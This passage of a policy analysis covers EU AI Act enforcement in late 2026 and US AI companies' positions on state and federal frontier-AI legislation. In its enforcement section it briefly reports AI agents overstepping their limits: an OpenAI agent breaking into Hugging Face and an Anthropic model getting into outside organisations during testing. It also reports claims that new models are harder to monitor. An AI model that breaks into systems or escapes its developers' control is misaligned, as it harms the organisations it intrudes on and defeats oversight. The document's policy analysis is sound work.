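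The Act's reach over foreign firms follows the approach of the 2023 proposal. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. A Chinese developer with European users therefore has the same duties as Mistral. Releasing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of Article 53's paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

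The rules are hard to enforce against such developers. An order to withdraw a model won't delete downloaded copies, and a developer with no staff or revenue in Europe may ignore a fine.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the Act has changed any non-signatory's practice, because most of the evidence goes to the AI Office and not to the public. Article 53's duty to publish a summary of training data is easier to check. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. But, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, the Commission could not enforce anything until August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers gave only cursory information in that first year, or none. The duty concerns copyright more than safety,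 but this response suggests that a legal duty without enforcement can work much like a voluntary pledge.

### The first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company, including for refusing to answer a formal request.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers didn't get these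 questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies got separate questions about copyright.

The harder cases are the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations during testing. In September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November it had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they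 affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no findings or fines against either company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

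Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. The Code, which both companies signed, covers development before release and lists sandboxes among its security measures, but signing a voluntary code can't widen the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover the kind of testing during which these agents got out.

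The regulator is also small. The unit responsible for enforcement has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone, and for higher pay and faster hiring to attract them.

### What a violation could cost

The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and California's category of large developers begins at the same number in dollars, $500 million.

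| Annual revenue | EU maximum | SB 53 maximum per violation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 15 million (3%) | 1 million (0.2%) |
| 50 billion | 1.5 billion (3%) | 1 million (0.002%) |

Suppose the larger company could earn an extra 100 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests. Under SB 53, a single violation would cost it at most 1 million, so the release would be profitable even if the state were certain to catch it. Under the Act, the expected fine exceeds the gain once the chance of a maximum fine is above one in fifteen. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to impose a fine as large as the Act's maximum.

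The Commission may never impose the maximum, and a 36-person unit may catch fewer than one violation in fifteen. Even so, the European penalty, unlike California's, rises with the size of the company. Losing access to the European market could cost a large developer more than either penalty.

### Self-declaration and the burden on developers

In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. The Code partly addresses this. Outside evaluators must normally test the model, and the AI Office can ask for a large random sample of test outputs and run its own evaluations. But the company chooses the evaluators,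 writes the report, and is usually the one that tells the Commission it has a systemic-risk model. With so few staff, the AI Office will have to accept much of what companies tell it without checking.

xAI and Meta make the opposite complaint, that Europe asks too much. Their rivals' signatures count against this to some extent. Mistral is far smaller than Meta and signed the whole Code, though the Act would have covered it either way and signing brings lighter supervision. Smaller companies can also file less detailed reports, and a model no riskier than one already accepted as safe escapes several of the heavier requirements.

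The burden depends more on how many companies the rules cover. The drafters wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or let companies contest the presumption quickly. A company with €100 million in revenue whose model passed the threshold could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its revenue, for breaking the rules, while SB 53 would impose no civil penalty on it. Unless the Commission keeps the threshold close to the frontier, the objection about burden will get stronger, because the rules will cover more companies whose models are no longer among the most capable.

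## What AI companies want the law to require, and the contest over a federal law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and the companies that such a law would cover are trying to shape it. Most large American developers now say they want some regulation, but they disagree about who should test a model, whether anyone should be able to stop its release, and whether states may keep their own laws. The state bills came first, and they give some idea of how each company responds to specific legislation.

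### Positions on the state bills

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener in August 2024, arguing that Congress, not the states, should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta objected too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that California should probably pass the bill.

Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the amended bill cautious support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the negotiations in a post in early December 2026, which 凤凰网 published in full in Chinese as *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says he drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He believed the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large company stayed neutral. Anthropic tried to soften the other large companies' opposition, but they found even the amended bill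 too strict.

SB 53 passed more easily, partly because it required less. Amodei says that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, and that the bill's drafters compromised so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53. Lobbying groups did, including the Chamber of Progress, which said the bill's "sweeping restrictions" would chill entrepreneurship. Companies can object through such groups without being named, so their public silence is weak evidence of neutrality. Meta was also planning two super PACs (funds that can spend without limit on elections) to support candidates friendly to AI, one of them focused on California.

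Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with a version of the competition argument. It wrote that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said the law would let them compete while staying open about dangerous capabilities, "creating a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Anthropic also said that it already followed the standards in the bill, so it can't have expected the law to burden it much.

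The companies have since split over a Massachusetts Senate bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks from their models every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Anthropic on one side and Google and OpenAI on the other. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in states including Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. OpenAI accepts some outside checks, since it supported Illinois's SB 315 with its yearly audits. But those audits check only compliance, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge how dangerous the models are.

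An empty cell below does not mean that the company stayed silent.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Massachusetts proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support once amended | Support | Support | Support | Pushed for a law stronger than SB 53 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public opposition | | Support | At odds with Anthropic |
| Google | Opposed | | | | At odds with Anthropic |
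| Meta | Opposed | No public opposition | | | |
| Microsoft | | | | | |
| xAI | Musk in favour | | | | |

### What each company asked of Washington

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, ended that uncertainty for cybersecurity, and he expects biological risks to follow.

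The essay proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

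No other company has asked for quite this, according to the comparison in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI wants to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, as the government's main tester, but has not addressed whether the center should be able to halt a release. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the company's approach "reverse federalism". States would each pass laws requiring a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, as a bridge to a national standard. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education. OpenAI has therefore moved some way from its position in a 2024 letter, when it wanted the states to leave frontier models alone.

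Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that the model met the requirements. Google presents this as an alternative to letting the government block releases at its discretion. Established audit firms would also audit each developer every year. At first, they would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own stated process, which would repeat the main weakness of SB 53.

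Microsoft's main policy statement, from 2023, proposed a new regulator that would license both advanced models and the data centres used to train them. This is stricter than anything OpenAI or Google now suggests.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any review before release, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes that companies give the government partly trained models, and provide technical staff to help examine them, while training continues. Officials might then learn of a dangerous ability sooner than they would from a test just before release. But as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, the proposal gives officials no power to delay the model and does not mention outside audits.

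Several leaders went further in the autumn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- compulsory risk assessments;
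- independent testing and audits;
- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- a wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help to develop the next one;
- a power to block training or release when the risk is too high.

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected other statements from the same few days. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Of these statements, only Amodei's resembles the outline of a statute. He also argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance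 is to mandate it in law." The remarks by Hassabis and Suleyman commit their companies to very little.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's public proposals are stricter than the bill it privately gave to Congress. The obvious comparison is with the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with cosponsors including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

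On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Both texts require outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and licensing for them, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Competition leads developers to cut corners in the same way, and the most careless developer has the most reason to pick the most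 lenient auditor. Amodei's June essay avoided this problem by proposing that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators. Anthropic's published framework even suggested assigning evaluators to companies at random, so the draft fell well short of what the company said it wanted.

The draft also makes a dangerous model hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group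 Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

Both texts would preempt (override) state laws on the same subject, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but would leave child-safety laws in place. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model.

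The draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. The worry in 2023 that early rules would become hard to change applies more to this draft than to any of the state laws. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

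Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft translated Anthropic's published framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept, and that they may treat that text as the starting point.

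Amodei conceded more in the December post that 凤凰网 translated, writing that Anthropic should not have presented the text like a finished bill and that its preemption was too broad. He had not read the text himself because he did not regard it as a serious attempt to pass a law. But he defended sending decisions through a process such as the courts. He argues that if an agency can block models at will, it never has to build a disciplined case and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify its decisions tends to become more rigorous.

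That is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but it does not explain why the draft requires the court to weigh only the downsides of blocking, or why evaluators are allowed to certify themselves.

### Preemption and the bills in Congress

In 2025 supporters of preemption tried to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Amodei opposed this publicly, and the attempt failed. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs courts to strike these laws down or Congress to override them.

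Later proposals offered federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. A draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). The same month, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). By November Amodei was asking for more, writing that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

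Congress has not passed preemption or a frontier safety law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement in September, when OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act will expire unless it passes before the current Congress ends.

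The next Congress may be keener to regulate, but Trump can veto any bill it passes. He wants to override state laws, while many of the safety groups that support regulation want Congress to leave states free to exceed the federal standard. A deal would probably need preemption narrow enough for those groups and broad enough for him. It's hard to see what terms would satisfy both, and the state laws remain in force until there is a deal.

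### Whether self-interest explains the companies' positions

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. Sacks argues that the requirements impose fixed costs that big labs can afford and start-ups can't, and that the requirements do not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

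The usual reply is that these laws exempt small firms. SB 53 places its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act also varies its duties by developer size. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would not have to write a framework under SB 53, so the law can hardly protect larger firms from its competition.

Sacks has a better case about firms just above the threshold. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. His objection is also stronger against Amodei's June plan, which has a compute threshold but mentions no exemption based on revenue. Even so, most small custom models would fall far below any threshold set near the frontier.

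VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. This may be true, but it is hard to combine with the point about exemptions, because a law that spares small firms the cost also leaves their models unchecked.

Smaller competitors have objected as well. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, among those pushing back against the large labs' calls for regulation. Cohere also had the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' grading of safety frameworks. It would therefore find a demanding law harder to comply with than most companies would, because it is small and has more to change. We can't tell from its opposition which of these reasons matters.

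Other critics object to Amodei's role in writing the rules. His December post drew nearly 1.9 million views, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), and many who replied asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. Some suspected he wanted to suppress the open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Amodei says congressional offices asked for the draft text. He also says he studied the economics of regulatory capture during the SB 1047 negotiations and concluded that it happens in some industries, but that critics misapply the idea to AI. Because he is the person under suspicion, the positions themselves are better evidence than his account of them.

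Many of those positions fit a simpler motive, which is that careful firms want their rivals to bear the same costs they do. In the competition argument's invented figures, a law that makes a careless rival careful raises a careful firm's earnings from 5 to 10, and the public also benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the two highest framework scores, both supported SB 315. Meta scored well below them and wants no review before release. If large firms mainly wanted to burden small ones, Meta should favour review, because it could afford compliance more easily than almost any other company.

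This motive doesn't explain the split over Massachusetts, because OpenAI's framework scored only one point below Anthropic's. Nor does it explain why OpenAI, which later scored highest on the White House pledges, opposed SB 1047. Both are better explained by a wish to accept moderate rules and prevent stricter ones. That wish would also explain Anthropic's October draft, which would have removed three state laws and left no quick way to replace them with anything stricter. Amodei's call for a federal floor is evidence against this explanation, but he published it after the backlash.

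A few positions fit none of these motives. In 2024 Musk supported the strictest bill of the period, even though xAI was a young company with weak safety practices. In July 2026 Google joined a statement endorsing open-weight models, which help its smaller rivals.

Anthropic's proposed waiting period is harder to classify. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a delay that applies to everyone could protect its lead. The waiting period would also hold back Anthropic's own products, and the company has already delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. That six-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice for a firm that attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution.

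Amodei's position on liability is the hardest to explain by self-interest. He wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain open to lawsuits even if they have complied with every safety law. A large developer trying to shape a federal bill to its own advantage would more likely ask for protection from lawsuits, which could be worth more to it than any burden the bill placed on a start-up. But so far he has made this commitment only in an essay, and the bill his company circulated a month before that essay was weaker than what his essays propose.
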